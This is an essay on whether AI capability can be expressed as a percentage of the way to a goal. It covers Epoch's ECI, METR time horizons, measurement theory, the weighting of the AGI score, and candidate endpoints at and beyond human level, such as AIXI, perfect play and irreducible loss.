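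A scale with an arbitrary zero can still be an interval scale, on which one could say that the step from GPT-5 to Astra was 70% as large as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. But the size of each step depends on the link function, the assumed curve that converts a score into a distance between ability and difficulty. With the usual logistic curve, going from 27% to 50% is one unit of progress, and so is going from 88% to 95%. With a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, the second step is less than a third as large as the first. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Epoch AI's paper on the method behind the index, tested both curves. According to Lewis, R² (the share of the variation in scores explained by the fit) was 0.8641 for the logistic curve and 0.8683 for the straight line, so the data give little reason to prefer either.

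Lewis concedes that this matters little for the overall trend. He replaced every model's ECI with its rank, which discards all information about the size of the steps, and found a correlation of about 0.97 between the scores and the ranks. Evenly spread scores always correlate closely with their ranks, so this doesn't prove that the steps are wrong. But because ranks would give nearly the same line, the straightness of the ECI's line is poor evidence that its steps are equal. Ranks also can't measure the speed of progress, because the same improvement would move the top rank up by one if a company released it all at once and by 100 if the company split it into 100 small releases.

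The index can also conflict with people's impressions. Epoch's paper estimated that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although the later step impressed many people less. The paper suggests that the many models released in between made GPT-5 less surprising, or that sparse data made the early estimates unreliable. Lewis thinks the estimated sizes follow from the assumptions behind them and were never likely to match anyone's impressions.

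### Benchmarks built around current models

Benchmark writers aim their tests at current models and those expected soon, because a test that every model passes or every model fails is useless. Lewis considers what would happen if AI stopped improving much while benchmark writers made tests that were only slightly harder but separated models more sharply. Small improvements would then produce large gains in scores, which could look like steady progress. The ECI's formula includes a slope for each benchmark to correct for this, but the correction works only if all benchmarks have link functions of the same shape. Mokken scaling drops that requirement, but it only ranks the models.

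Lewis found some evidence that the tests did change. Benchmarks released since the start of 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply, on average, as earlier ones. Many of the new tests also cover mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which the "reasoning models" of that period were particularly good at. Epoch found that the ECI began rising faster in 2024, and Lewis suspects that part of this acceleration came from testing reasoning models on tasks that suited them.

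METR's time horizons also began growing faster around 2024, but this may not be independent confirmation of a speedup. METR's suite combines very short software tasks with longer ones, and growth accelerates at about the point where models finish the short ones. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, a constant rate of improvement would produce the same acceleration.

Changing Claude Opus 4.6's data so that the model passes every short task it failed lowers its 50% horizon by about 25%. This is odd, because a model that does better on easy tasks shouldn't get a worse score. It happens because the fitted curve has one slope for the whole suite. Removing the failures on short tasks makes the curve steeper, so it falls to 50% at a shorter task length.

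Lewis rightly calls his explanation of the 2024 acceleration "far from conclusive". The same pattern would appear if AI progress had sped up and Epoch's formula had corrected for the sharper tests as intended. Epoch also checked other data and found no acceleration on WeirdML, a single benchmark on machine-learning problems, but did find one on a set of mathematics tests. Lewis can fit both results into his account. Still, two measures that share a possible flaw shouldn't count as independent evidence.

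### If horizons measured capability directly

Lewis puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes (METR's first estimate was 289) and that of Opus 4.6 at 719. He argues that if capability were proportional to the horizon, the 426-minute gain from 4.5 to 4.6 would exceed all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On the 80% horizon, the same step is about 40% of all earlier progress, which is still a lot for a new version of one product.

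This happens with all exponential growth. If something doubles every six months, it grows more in the last seven months than in all the time before. The last doubling of Bartlett's bacteria produced more bacteria than all the earlier doublings combined, but that doesn't make the count wrong. So the argument doesn't undermine the horizon as a measure of time. It works only against someone who says that hours measure capability itself and who agrees, as most people probably would, that Opus 4.6 wasn't such an enormous advance.

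Lewis also offers a reason why measuring in hours might exaggerate progress. As a task gets steadily harder, the time a person needs for it seems to grow exponentially. He could recall an answer from the times tables much faster than a child who has to work it out, but a doctoral exam question in mathematics might take him weeks with the textbooks, far longer than a doctoral student would need. Research on how long people take to answer test questions fits this pattern. The times form roughly a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and a more able person is faster by a constant factor. If that also holds for METR's tasks, exponential growth in the horizon corresponds to roughly linear growth in ability, and the logarithmic axis is better.

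The same research implies that a task's length depends on who does it. METR found that its own engineers were about ten times as fast as the outsiders it timed on tasks from METR's own code. If every task in the suite took a tenth of the time, Opus 4.6's horizon would be 72 minutes. Its progress toward a work-month would fall from 7% to 0.7% measured in minutes, and from 71% to 46% measured in doublings from one minute.

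Lewis admits that one could take the opposite view. Ears respond roughly to the logarithm of loudness, and intuitions about ability may compress reality in the same way. If so, hours are the true scale and the feeling of steady progress is an illusion. No experiment on AI models could settle this. He also accepts that people can often compare steps of very different size without a unit to measure them in. Nearly everyone would say that North Korea is further below the United States in democracy than the United States is below Iceland. The claim that AI improved more between 2020 and 2026 than between 2014 and 2016 may be a sensible judgement of this kind, but it doesn't yield a percentage.

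### Winning odds

Games show that a ratio scale of ability is possible. The Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians use for contests between pairs of players, gives each player a strength so that

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

where a and b are the strengths of A and B. A player of strength zero always loses, and doubling a player's strength doubles that player's odds against every opponent. The Elo rating in chess is a logarithm of the same strength, which is why it has no true zero: a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning at any level, but a player rated 3,000 isn't twice as good as one rated 1,500. (Strictly, the 64% includes draws, each counted as half a win.)

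Chess also has enough games to test the link function. Chess statisticians replaced the normal curve with the logistic curve because weaker players were winning more often than the normal curve predicted. AI benchmarks have far fewer results at the extremes, and those results are noisy.

One can treat a test as an opponent that the model beats with each correct answer. A model that scores 50% has even odds, and one that scores 33% has odds of one to two, so the first has twice the strength. METR's formula fits this scheme too. It is the same as

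p = h^β / (h^β + t^β)

where h is the model's horizon, t the length of the task and β the slope. A model's strength is therefore h^β. If Opus 4.6 has the slope of 0.58 worked out earlier for Opus 4.5, doubling its horizon multiplies its odds by only 1.5, and its position on the way to a work-month is (719 / 10,020)^0.58, or 22%.

This fourth percentage is easier to justify than the other three because it has a true zero and a definite meaning. It means that the model's odds of success on a month-long task of METR's kind would be 22% of even odds, or a success rate of about 18%. But it extrapolates far beyond the tasks METR has, and its meaning is limited to tasks of that kind. Lewis points out that a model which beats another on 99.9% of programming problems has odds of about 1,000 to one, yet few programmers would call it 1,000 times as good. The second of Lewis's two steps is usually the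 hard part outside games, but chess barely needs it because winning games is nearly the whole of the ability.

### Equal steps from order alone

In 1964 the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed that order alone is sometimes enough to construct an interval scale. Their theory, conjoint measurement, applies when two things combine to produce a result, as a model's ability and a test's difficulty combine to produce a score. If the order of the results meets certain conditions, ability and difficulty can be given numbers on an interval scale that add up to reproduce that order. The theory doesn't require assuming a link function, so it avoids the objection that Epoch's equal steps are equal by assumption.

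The tests must have the same order of difficulty for every model, and the models must rank in the same order on every test. Another rule links three models with three tests. If model A does at least as well on the medium test as model B does on the easy one, and B does at least as well on the hard test as model C does on the medium one, then A must do at least as well on the hard test as C does on the easy one. Two further technical conditions rule out gaps in the scale and infinitely large differences.

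AI results easily break the first rule. The two Google models swapped ranks between the easier and the hardest parts of FrontierMath. Even the ECI's formula breaks the rule, because benchmarks have different slopes. For example, one benchmark could have a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, and another a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.05.

| Model's ECI | Score on the steep benchmark | Score on the shallow benchmark |
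|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2% | 32% |
| 170 | 98% | 78% |

The steep benchmark is much harder than the other one for the weaker model but easier for the stronger model, so neither benchmark is harder in general.

The Rasch model avoids this by requiring all tests to have the same slope. An extra unit of ability then multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every test. Under the ECI's formula, ten extra points multiply the odds by 2.7 on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 and by 7.4 on one with a slope of 0.2. A team could try to get a true interval scale by assembling AI benchmarks with equal slopes. But the good fit wouldn't prove much, because the team would have chosen the benchmarks for fitting the model, and it would need to check the scale against something else.

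The psychologist Joel Michell finds a paradox in this. If tests became perfect, so that every model above a threshold passed and every model below it failed, the results would only rank the models. The equal steps exist only because models sometimes fail tasks they can usually do, so a better measurement would destroy the scale. Lewis doubts that the objection is fatal, because a success rate carries more information than a pass or a fail, provided that the randomness reflects ability. He says a successful Rasch scale would be "the right ruler for the wrong thing", an accurate measure of how well models answer the questions. That seems fair, but such a scale would still be better than what exists now, because the only remaining dispute would be about how well the questions represent the work.

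### Rating tasks by what they demand

In a comment under *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a reader recommends the General Scales framework, comparing it to an IQ test rather than a school exam. For its test battery, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), researchers wrote 18 rubrics describing what a task can demand, such as subject knowledge or logical reasoning. A language model uses these rubrics to assign each question a level on every scale. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time.

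Since the levels come from written descriptions, they don't shift when new models arrive, as the ECI's difficulties can. A model's profile is also more useful than a single number for predicting whether the model can do a particular job, because one can compare the profile with the job's demands. But the steps from level 3 to 4 and from 4 to 5 are equal only if the people who wrote the rubric succeeded in making them equal. Similarly, on the hardness scale for minerals, each mineral scratches the one below it, but nobody assumes the steps are equal. Turning a profile of 18 abilities into an overall percentage also requires deciding how much each ability counts.

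### Hours, money and probabilities

The practical reply to Lewis is that people don't need units of capability, because hours and money are already meaningful. One reader commented on his essay that practically everyone who works on these metrics agrees with him. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* is as sceptical as Lewis about test scores but less sceptical about time horizons, the profits of AI agents, and how much AI speeds up people's work. For example, "the model completes half of the software tasks that take a newcomer 12 hours" has a definite meaning, and a work-month is 14 times that long.

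Hours are a meaningful unit for a model's time horizon, but they don't measure the share of a job it can do. A model that can do half of all 12-hour tasks can't necessarily do a day and a half of somebody's work. Lewis notes that horizons grew from about one hour to about five between METR's trial in which AI slowed programmers down and the follow-up in which it sped them up. The horizon grew fivefold while AI's effect on programmers' speed changed only modestly, and the effect on speed is closer to what an employer wants to know.

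Lewis considers economic measures the least bad summary. He writes that it is unclear whether anyone should care if the ECI reaches 300, but everyone knows why a doubling of unemployment would matter. Money has a true zero and real multiples, but economic measures reflect prices, competition and habits as well as what models can do, and they usually respond late. They are also no safer to extrapolate. Another reader calculated that, on its present trend, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years.

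Temperature scales once had the same problem. Mercury and alcohol expand differently, so early mercury and alcohol thermometers disagreed, and physicists needed a long exchange between theory and experiment before they had a scale they could trust. Lewis hopes for something similar in AI but doesn't expect it soon. A reader objected that even the kelvin is partly a convention, since cooling something by one degree is far harder near absolute zero than at room temperature. Engineers use the scale anyway because it helps them predict things they need to know, and AI researchers could judge their own scales by whether they do the same.

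One new index runs from 0 to 1 but is not presented as a measure of capability. Caruso, the founder of the company Q16, has a panel answer concrete questions about what changed in AI each quarter and turns the answers into a probability about how close AI is to a defined threshold. Probabilities have their own scale, so a figure of 0.4 can make sense, though many readers will surely take it to mean that AI is 40% of the way there. Caruso acknowledges that the threshold is still open to the objections Lewis raises against capability, and calls that part unsolved.

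## Setting the endpoint at human level

Most people who rate AI progress as a percentage put 100% at human level. Human-level ability already exists and anyone can test it, whereas Ge and colleagues had to infer their ceiling from the bend in a curve. Employers care about this endpoint because they choose between AI and people for the same work. It also matters for policy, because a treaty could hardly set a pause at an unknown fraction of AI's full potential. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines a proposal under which the United States and China would pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart in 2040.

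The difficulty is deciding which humans to use. The endpoint could be the ability of an average adult, an educated one, or the best expert in each field, and these levels are far apart.

### The AGI score

The best-known percentage comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper scores AI systems on ten domains derived from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the account of human abilities behind most modern IQ tests. Each domain is worth 10 points, split among smaller tests. Mathematics, for example, has 2 points each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus.

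| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

No 2026 model seems to have an official score. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their project page, so the latest score there, 57%, is for a model from August 2025.

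If each domain kept improving at its own rate, the total would never reach 100%, because 23 of the 43 missing points are in memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, where GPT-5 scored exactly what GPT-4 did. A projection from the totals alone leaves out this lack of progress. AI gained 30 points in the 29 months between the two models, and at that rate it would gain the remaining 43 by early 2029.

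The score also doesn't count progress beyond the endpoint. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, so GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result on FrontierMath's hardest tier would not raise the mathematics score. That is reasonable for a measure of the distance to human level.

GPT-5's zero for memory storage means it can't take in something new today and recall it tomorrow. Companies work around this by giving models long context windows (the text a model can consider at once). Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they hide the weakness. Another grader might let a model keep notes and give it some points. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) lists the conditions for memory tests, the weights and the method of adding up scores among the choices the scheme leaves open.

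### Changing the weights

Suppose that someone who cares mostly about office work gives 20% each to knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, and divides the other 40% equally among the remaining seven domains. GPT-5's scores in the first three are 90%, 100% and 100%, and its average in the other seven is 40%. Its total is therefore

0.2 × (90 + 100 + 100) + 0.4 × 40 = 58 + 16 = 74%

Someone who cares mostly about memory might give the 20% weights to the three memory domains instead. GPT-5 scores 40%, 0% and 40% in those domains and averages 70% in the others, so its total would be 16 + 28 = 44%.

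| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 27% | 57% |
| Extra weight on knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics | 41% | 74% |
| Extra weight on the three memory domains | 24% | 44% |
| Weakest domain only | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 in every domain, so it cannot rank below GPT-4 no matter how the domains are weighted. Its distance from the endpoint, however, can change with the weights.

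The choice of domains also affects the score. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues started from a list of 16 broad human abilities and excluded six physical or sensory ones, such as touch and smell. If all 16 counted equally and a model without a body got zero for those six, GPT-5 would score 36%.

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to equal weights because failures in different domains have different consequences. A system with 90% for speed and nothing for memory storage gets 9 points for the two, but Reynolds doubts that a system that can't retain anything new should be called generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues mostly concede this. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, warn that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia, and recommend publishing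 the full profile of scores with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to build the engine comparison into the arithmetic with a generalised mean of the ten domain scores:

M = ((s₁^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more, and as p approaches negative infinity, only the lowest score counts. GPT-5's total is 58%, but Fourati gets 16% with the geometric mean (the limit as p approaches 0) and 0% with the harmonic mean (p = −1). Averaging over all values of p from −1 to 1 gives 24%.

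GPT-5's geometric mean of 16% depends heavily on a constant that Fourati chose. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so a single zero would make the result zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with one millionth. If the constant were 1% instead, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 39%.

Fourati also argues that 24% is more realistic than 58% because it is closer to GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of logic puzzles. But a benchmark score depends on how hard its writers made the questions. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think later scored 84.6% on the same puzzles, which surely doesn't mean it is 84.6% of the way to human level.

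The right way to combine scores depends on whether strengths can make up for weaknesses in a given task. A system with poor long-term memory can still translate a page, and an average over the relevant skills describes it fairly well. But an employee who forgot every conversation overnight would be hard to keep, however good they were at mathematics, so an employer looking for a system to fully replace a worker should pay most attention to the lowest scores.

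### Which person stands at 100%

A university graduate wouldn't necessarily get 100% on the AGI score. Hendrycks and colleagues intend that mark for someone "highly proficient" in everything they test, which presumably excludes most graduates. It is unclear how far below 100% graduates would fall, and Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) complain in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that existing schemes lack robust comparisons with people.

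In a framework developed at Google DeepMind, Burnell and colleagues propose giving AI systems and a large sample of adults the same tasks under the same conditions. The sample would represent adults with at least an upper secondary education. For each of ten faculties, a system's result would be the percentage of the sample it outperforms.

Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Burnell and colleagues leave speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware, and would measure it separately. Dropping speed from the AGI score would raise GPT-5's result from 57% to 60%.

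This is a better way to define the endpoint, but so far it is only a plan. Burnell and colleagues profile only hypothetical systems, and they say good tests are scarce for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. They also don't combine the ten results into a total. Their framework can therefore rank one system above another only if the first leads in some faculties and trails in none. It can't rank a system at the 90th percentile in reasoning and the 20th in social cognition against one at the 60th in both.

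A system above the median in all ten faculties would be much better than a typical person. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten. But people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed bell curves, one person in 11 would be above the median in all ten. So a system could fail this test of human level and still have a better profile than most people in the sample.

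### Ordering systems by level

Google DeepMind's earlier scheme, the Levels of AGI, sorts systems into levels instead of giving a percentage of the way to AGI. Morris and colleagues published it in 2023 as a grid, with rows for performance and columns for narrow and general systems. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person. A "competent" one reaches the median of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th percentile, and a "virtuoso" one the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as an emerging general system and the best chess engines as superhuman narrow ones. They graded autonomy, or how much a system does without supervision, on a separate scale.

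The grid can order two systems in the same column. It can't rank a chess engine against a chatbot, which seems right, since they differ in both row and column. The steps between levels also aren't equal. If skill follows a bell curve, the median is 1.28 standard deviations below the 90th percentile, which is 1.04 below the 99th. The distance to the superhuman level has no fixed value, because it depends on the best person anyone has found. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the more practical problem that nobody has the job of certifying that a system has reached a level, except the people who proposed the scheme, some of whom work at a company that builds these systems.

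OpenAI's five levels of AI, which Bloomberg reported in July 2024, are chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations. Agents would act for a user over several days, innovators would help with invention, and the final level would do the work of a whole organisation. OpenAI told its staff at the time that it was on the first level and close to the second.

AI doesn't have to reach these levels in order. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of its four-to-eight-hour research tasks, well short of dependable work over several days. Yet OpenAI had already announced a proposed solution to Navier–Stokes, a famous open problem in the mathematics of fluids. If the proof is correct, it looks like the work of an innovator. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) adds that an unreleased model produced the proof and GPT-6 Astra then checked it, so anyone using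 the levels must also decide whether they apply to a single model or to everything a company has built. The five names are useful for describing products, but they don't measure AI's overall progress.

### Halfway on an index can be late in time

In Gan's model, the capability index F is 0 when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and reaches its endpoint, 1, when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. AI can have some ability and still score below 0. The trailing country, for example, starts at −0.058.

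In the baseline calibration, capability grows at the rate

dF/dt = θ · 10^F · √(xK)

where K is the leading developer's total computing capacity, x is the share it spends on making AI more capable, and θ is a constant. Capacity doubles every six months, so its square root doubles every year. The factor 10^F represents AI's help with research, which makes progress ten times as fast at the end as at the start for the same computing. Gan sets θ so that the whole process takes 18 months, and solving the equation gives these values:

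| Months elapsed | F |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 0.29 |
| 15 | 0.49 |
| 17 | 0.75 |
| 18 | 1 |

The first half of the index takes about 15 months and the second half about 3. An observer who saw F reach 0.10 after six months and expected the same pace to continue would predict another 54 months, but only 12 remain. Much of this acceleration comes from AI's help with research. Without the factor 10^F, and with θ reset to keep the total at 18 months, the halfway point would come after about 11 months.

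Gan calls the calibration behind these numbers illustrative, so they are not a forecast. The 18 months is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan also tries 36 months. No milestone marks F = 0.5. Replacing F with its square root, which is also 0 and 1 at the two milestones, would move the halfway point from month 15 to month 11 without any change in the AI. But the milestones have meaning, so "three months before AI surpasses every scientist" would be a more useful warning than "50%".

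### How long AI takes to cross the human range

The choice of which human to use as the endpoint determines the answer if AI takes decades to go from the level of a weak performer to that of the best, but hardly matters if it takes a few weeks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, has argued that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny on the scale of possible minds, which would suggest that AI will cross it quickly.

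Chess programs took 30 years to go from amateur to champion level. Mac Hack entered human tournaments in 1967 and played at amateur level. In 1988 Deep Thought became the first program to beat a grandmaster, Bent Larsen, in a tournament game. Nine years later, in 1997, Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

Go took even longer. Albert Zobrist's program could beat complete beginners in 1968, but no program beat a player of Lee Sedol's class in an even match until AlphaGo beat Lee in 2016. A year later, Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero from random moves, and within three days it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee. The field's 48 years are the relevant figure for a claim about AI's progress, since AlphaGo Zero's three days came after researchers had found the method.

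Recent crossings have been much faster. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions on which specialists score about 65% in their own fields and experts from other fields about 34%, according to CodeSOTA's *reasoning benchmarks*. GPT-4 scored 39% when the questions appeared in November 2023, and OpenAI's o1 passed the specialists in September 2024. The best score was 91.9% by April 2026. (The human scores are for the full set of questions and the later model scores for a selected part of it, so the comparison is rough.)

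ARC-AGI-3 took even less time. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that within six months of the test's release, Astra beat the human benchmark for efficiency on 96% of the levels, using about half as many actions as people on average. Astra still scored well below people on the Standard harness.

These cases don't prove that crossings in general are speeding up. The chess figure covers the range from amateurs to the world champion, while the GPQA figure covers only the gap between experts working outside their field and those working within it. Benchmark writers also choose questions that current models narrowly fail, which makes quick crossings more likely. Still, AI took decades to cross the human range in board games and less than a year on some written tests, so no standard width applies to all of human ability.

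Another estimate comes from the tenfold difference in speed between METR's engineers and outsiders, which amounts to 3.3 doublings of the time horizon. If the horizon doubles every four months, timing the tasks with the faster engineers instead of outsiders would delay the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by about 13 months. An error of that size matters much more in a two-year forecast than in a twenty-year one.

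### Above and below people at once

Human level is hard to represent as a single point because AI can reach it in different abilities decades apart. Pocket calculators were already superhuman at arithmetic, while GPT-5, released decades later, scored zero for storing new memories.

This is partly why people could disagree so widely about Astra. After its release in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society points out that neither gave a definition or a test. It compares Astra's FrontierMath result with scores of only 41.4% on AutomationBench and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, two tests of practical computer work. The comparison also includes a test by Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who would accept success at eight of ten very different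 tasks as strong evidence of generality. This threshold is another way of weighting the results, since a system can pass after failing any two tasks, but not more.

Others date AGI's arrival earlier or dispute it. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that AGI came with the first language models, which were general though barely articulate. Joscha Bach, a researcher who used the term long before companies did, thinks that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the whole internet. Agüera y Arcas is talking about breadth and Bach about how efficiently a system learns, so better test scores wouldn't settle their disagreement.

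If an endpoint requires human level in every domain, the first system to reach it will probably be far above people in most of them. For example, by the time an AI can remember last week as well as an office worker, it will have been better than that worker at mathematics for years. A score of 100% would then mean that the system was no longer below human level in any domain, but it would indicate very little about how capable the system was overall.

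There is also little reason to expect progress to stop at human level. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point". Chess programs kept improving after one beat the world champion in 1997, but a scale that ended at the champion's level would have stayed at 100% ever since.

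## Setting the endpoint above human level

A scale that measures progress beyond the best person needs a higher endpoint, and nobody has observed a system at one. There are four theoretical candidates, all of them limits, though not all are limits on capability.

| Candidate | What it bounds | Can anyone compute it? | Does it bound capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best possible agent | average reward over all computable environments | no | yes, but only under a chosen set of weights |
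| Perfect play | the result of a game | for checkers, yes; for chess, not so far | only within the game |
| Irreducible loss | accuracy in predicting text | no, only estimate it from a fitted curve | no |
| Physical limits | operations per second in a given mass | yes | no |

### The best possible agent

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They wanted a measure that would work for a person, a fly or a chess computer. An IQ score wouldn't do, because it only compares people with one another. Their formula is

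Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, is anything that receives actions and returns observations and rewards. The sum runs over every environment that a computer program could describe and that never gives a total reward above 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

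Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so one with a 20-bit program counts about a thousandth as much as one with a 10-bit program. This weighting formalises Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. Deep Blue would score very low, because chess is a single, fairly complex environment and Deep Blue could do nothing in the others. A crude program that kept a table of which actions had led to rewards would score higher. Legg and Hutter don't know how people would score. They suggest that the human brain is so specialised for human senses that some learning algorithms might not score much lower.

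The scale's maximum is the score of AIXI, a hypothetical agent that Hutter devised. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience, weights each one as the formula does, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

But nobody can calculate that maximum. Finding K would require knowing which shorter programs eventually produce the right description and which run forever, and no general procedure can determine this. A longer search can lower the estimate of K but can't show that the estimate is final. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable" and try to turn it into a practical test. One way, suggested earlier by Legg and Hutter, is to generate environments at random and weight an agent's results by the lengths of the programs. That would produce a rough score, but nobody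 could run AIXI on the same test to find out what score counts as 100%.

The weights are a deeper problem, because the length of a program depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter knew that changing this machine could change how agents compare, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that it can be large. In one environment they construct, one first action brings the full reward forever and the other brings nothing. They choose a reference machine that gives this environment a weight of 0.999 and leaves 0.001 for all the others. An agent that starts with the right action scores above 0.999, and one that starts with the wrong action scores below 0.001.

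AIXI can score poorly on this measure. Whatever its first action is, someone can choose an environment that punishes that action and a machine that gives that environment nearly all the weight. Leike and Hutter also prove that on a suitable machine, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. Notably, even though Hutter invented AIXI, they conclude that the scores are entirely subjective.

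Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring a short translation between the chosen machine and some standard machine doesn't help much, since someone still has to choose the standard. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to using Occam's razor at all, but supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments. Some weighting is unavoidable, because a sum over infinitely many environments can't count them all equally. Changing the weights moved GPT-5's AGI score between 44% and 74%, but on this scale it can move a single agent from almost the bottom to almost the top.

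### Perfect play

A game can have a verifiable endpoint above human level. *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) reported that checkers is a draw if neither player makes a mistake. The game has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, and dozens of computers had worked on the problem almost continuously since 1989. According to Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers*, a program by Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the work, had surpassed human players more than a decade before the game was solved.

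The proof covers the usual starting position. The University of Alberta (2007) reported that its researchers had to solve 19 of the three-move openings for the proof and planned to solve the rest later. Chow (2007), in *Checkers is a draw*, noted that perfect play from an arbitrary position was known only when eight or fewer pieces were on the board.

Even a perfect player can improve against weaker opponents. In checkers, several moves often preserve a draw, and a program that chooses among them at random will win fewer games against people than one that chooses the moves people find hardest to answer. Both programs have reached the endpoint of perfect play, but checkers players would probably call the second one stronger.

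Nobody has solved chess, which has something like 10^24 times as many positions as checkers. Still, the best engines draw almost every game that starts from a balanced position, so perfect play probably leads to a draw as well. (The engines could conceivably share a blind spot.) So many draws compress the ratings. If an engine loses a share q of its games against a perfect player and draws the rest, its score is (1 − q)/2, and its Elo rating is

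400 · log10((1 + q) / (1 − q))

points below the perfect player's.

| Games lost to a perfect player | Elo points below perfection |
|---|---|
| 50% | 191 |
| 10% | 35 |
| 1% | 3.5 |
| 0.1% | 0.35 |

Cutting losses from 50% to 10% gains 156 rating points, while cutting them from 1% to 0.1% gains about 3. A graph of the ratings would flatten, and here the flattening would reflect a real ceiling, since there is almost nothing more to win in balanced games. But the plateau comes partly from the starting positions. When testers start games from lopsided openings, in which one side has to defend a difficult position, the same engines draw less often and their ratings spread out again.

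Few other jobs have anything like perfect play. A mathematical proof can be flawless, but there are always more theorems to find, and nobody could prove that a legal brief or a business plan was the best possible.

### The floor in predicting text

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. The model's loss is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Loss can't fall to zero on ordinary writing, however good the model is, because the preceding text doesn't fully determine the next token. For example, "she ordered a cup of" might continue with "tea" or "coffee".

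In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

to their losses. N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The second term is the loss that comes from the model's limited size, and the third is the loss that comes from limited data. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow, which leaves E, the irreducible loss. This is a ceiling turned upside down.

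In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the fit using 240 data points, which they recovered by reading the colours of the dots in a published graph. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, which a lead author of the 2022 work confirmed, and that rounding the published coefficients had made the predictions worse. The two sets of coefficients give different results for Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text.

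| | 2022 coefficients | 2024 re-estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Loss from limited size | 406.4 / N^0.34 = 0.083 | 482 / N^0.3478 = 0.081 |
| Loss from limited data | 410.7 / D^0.28 = 0.163 | 2,085 / D^0.3658 = 0.075 |
| Reducible part | about 0.25 | about 0.16 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |

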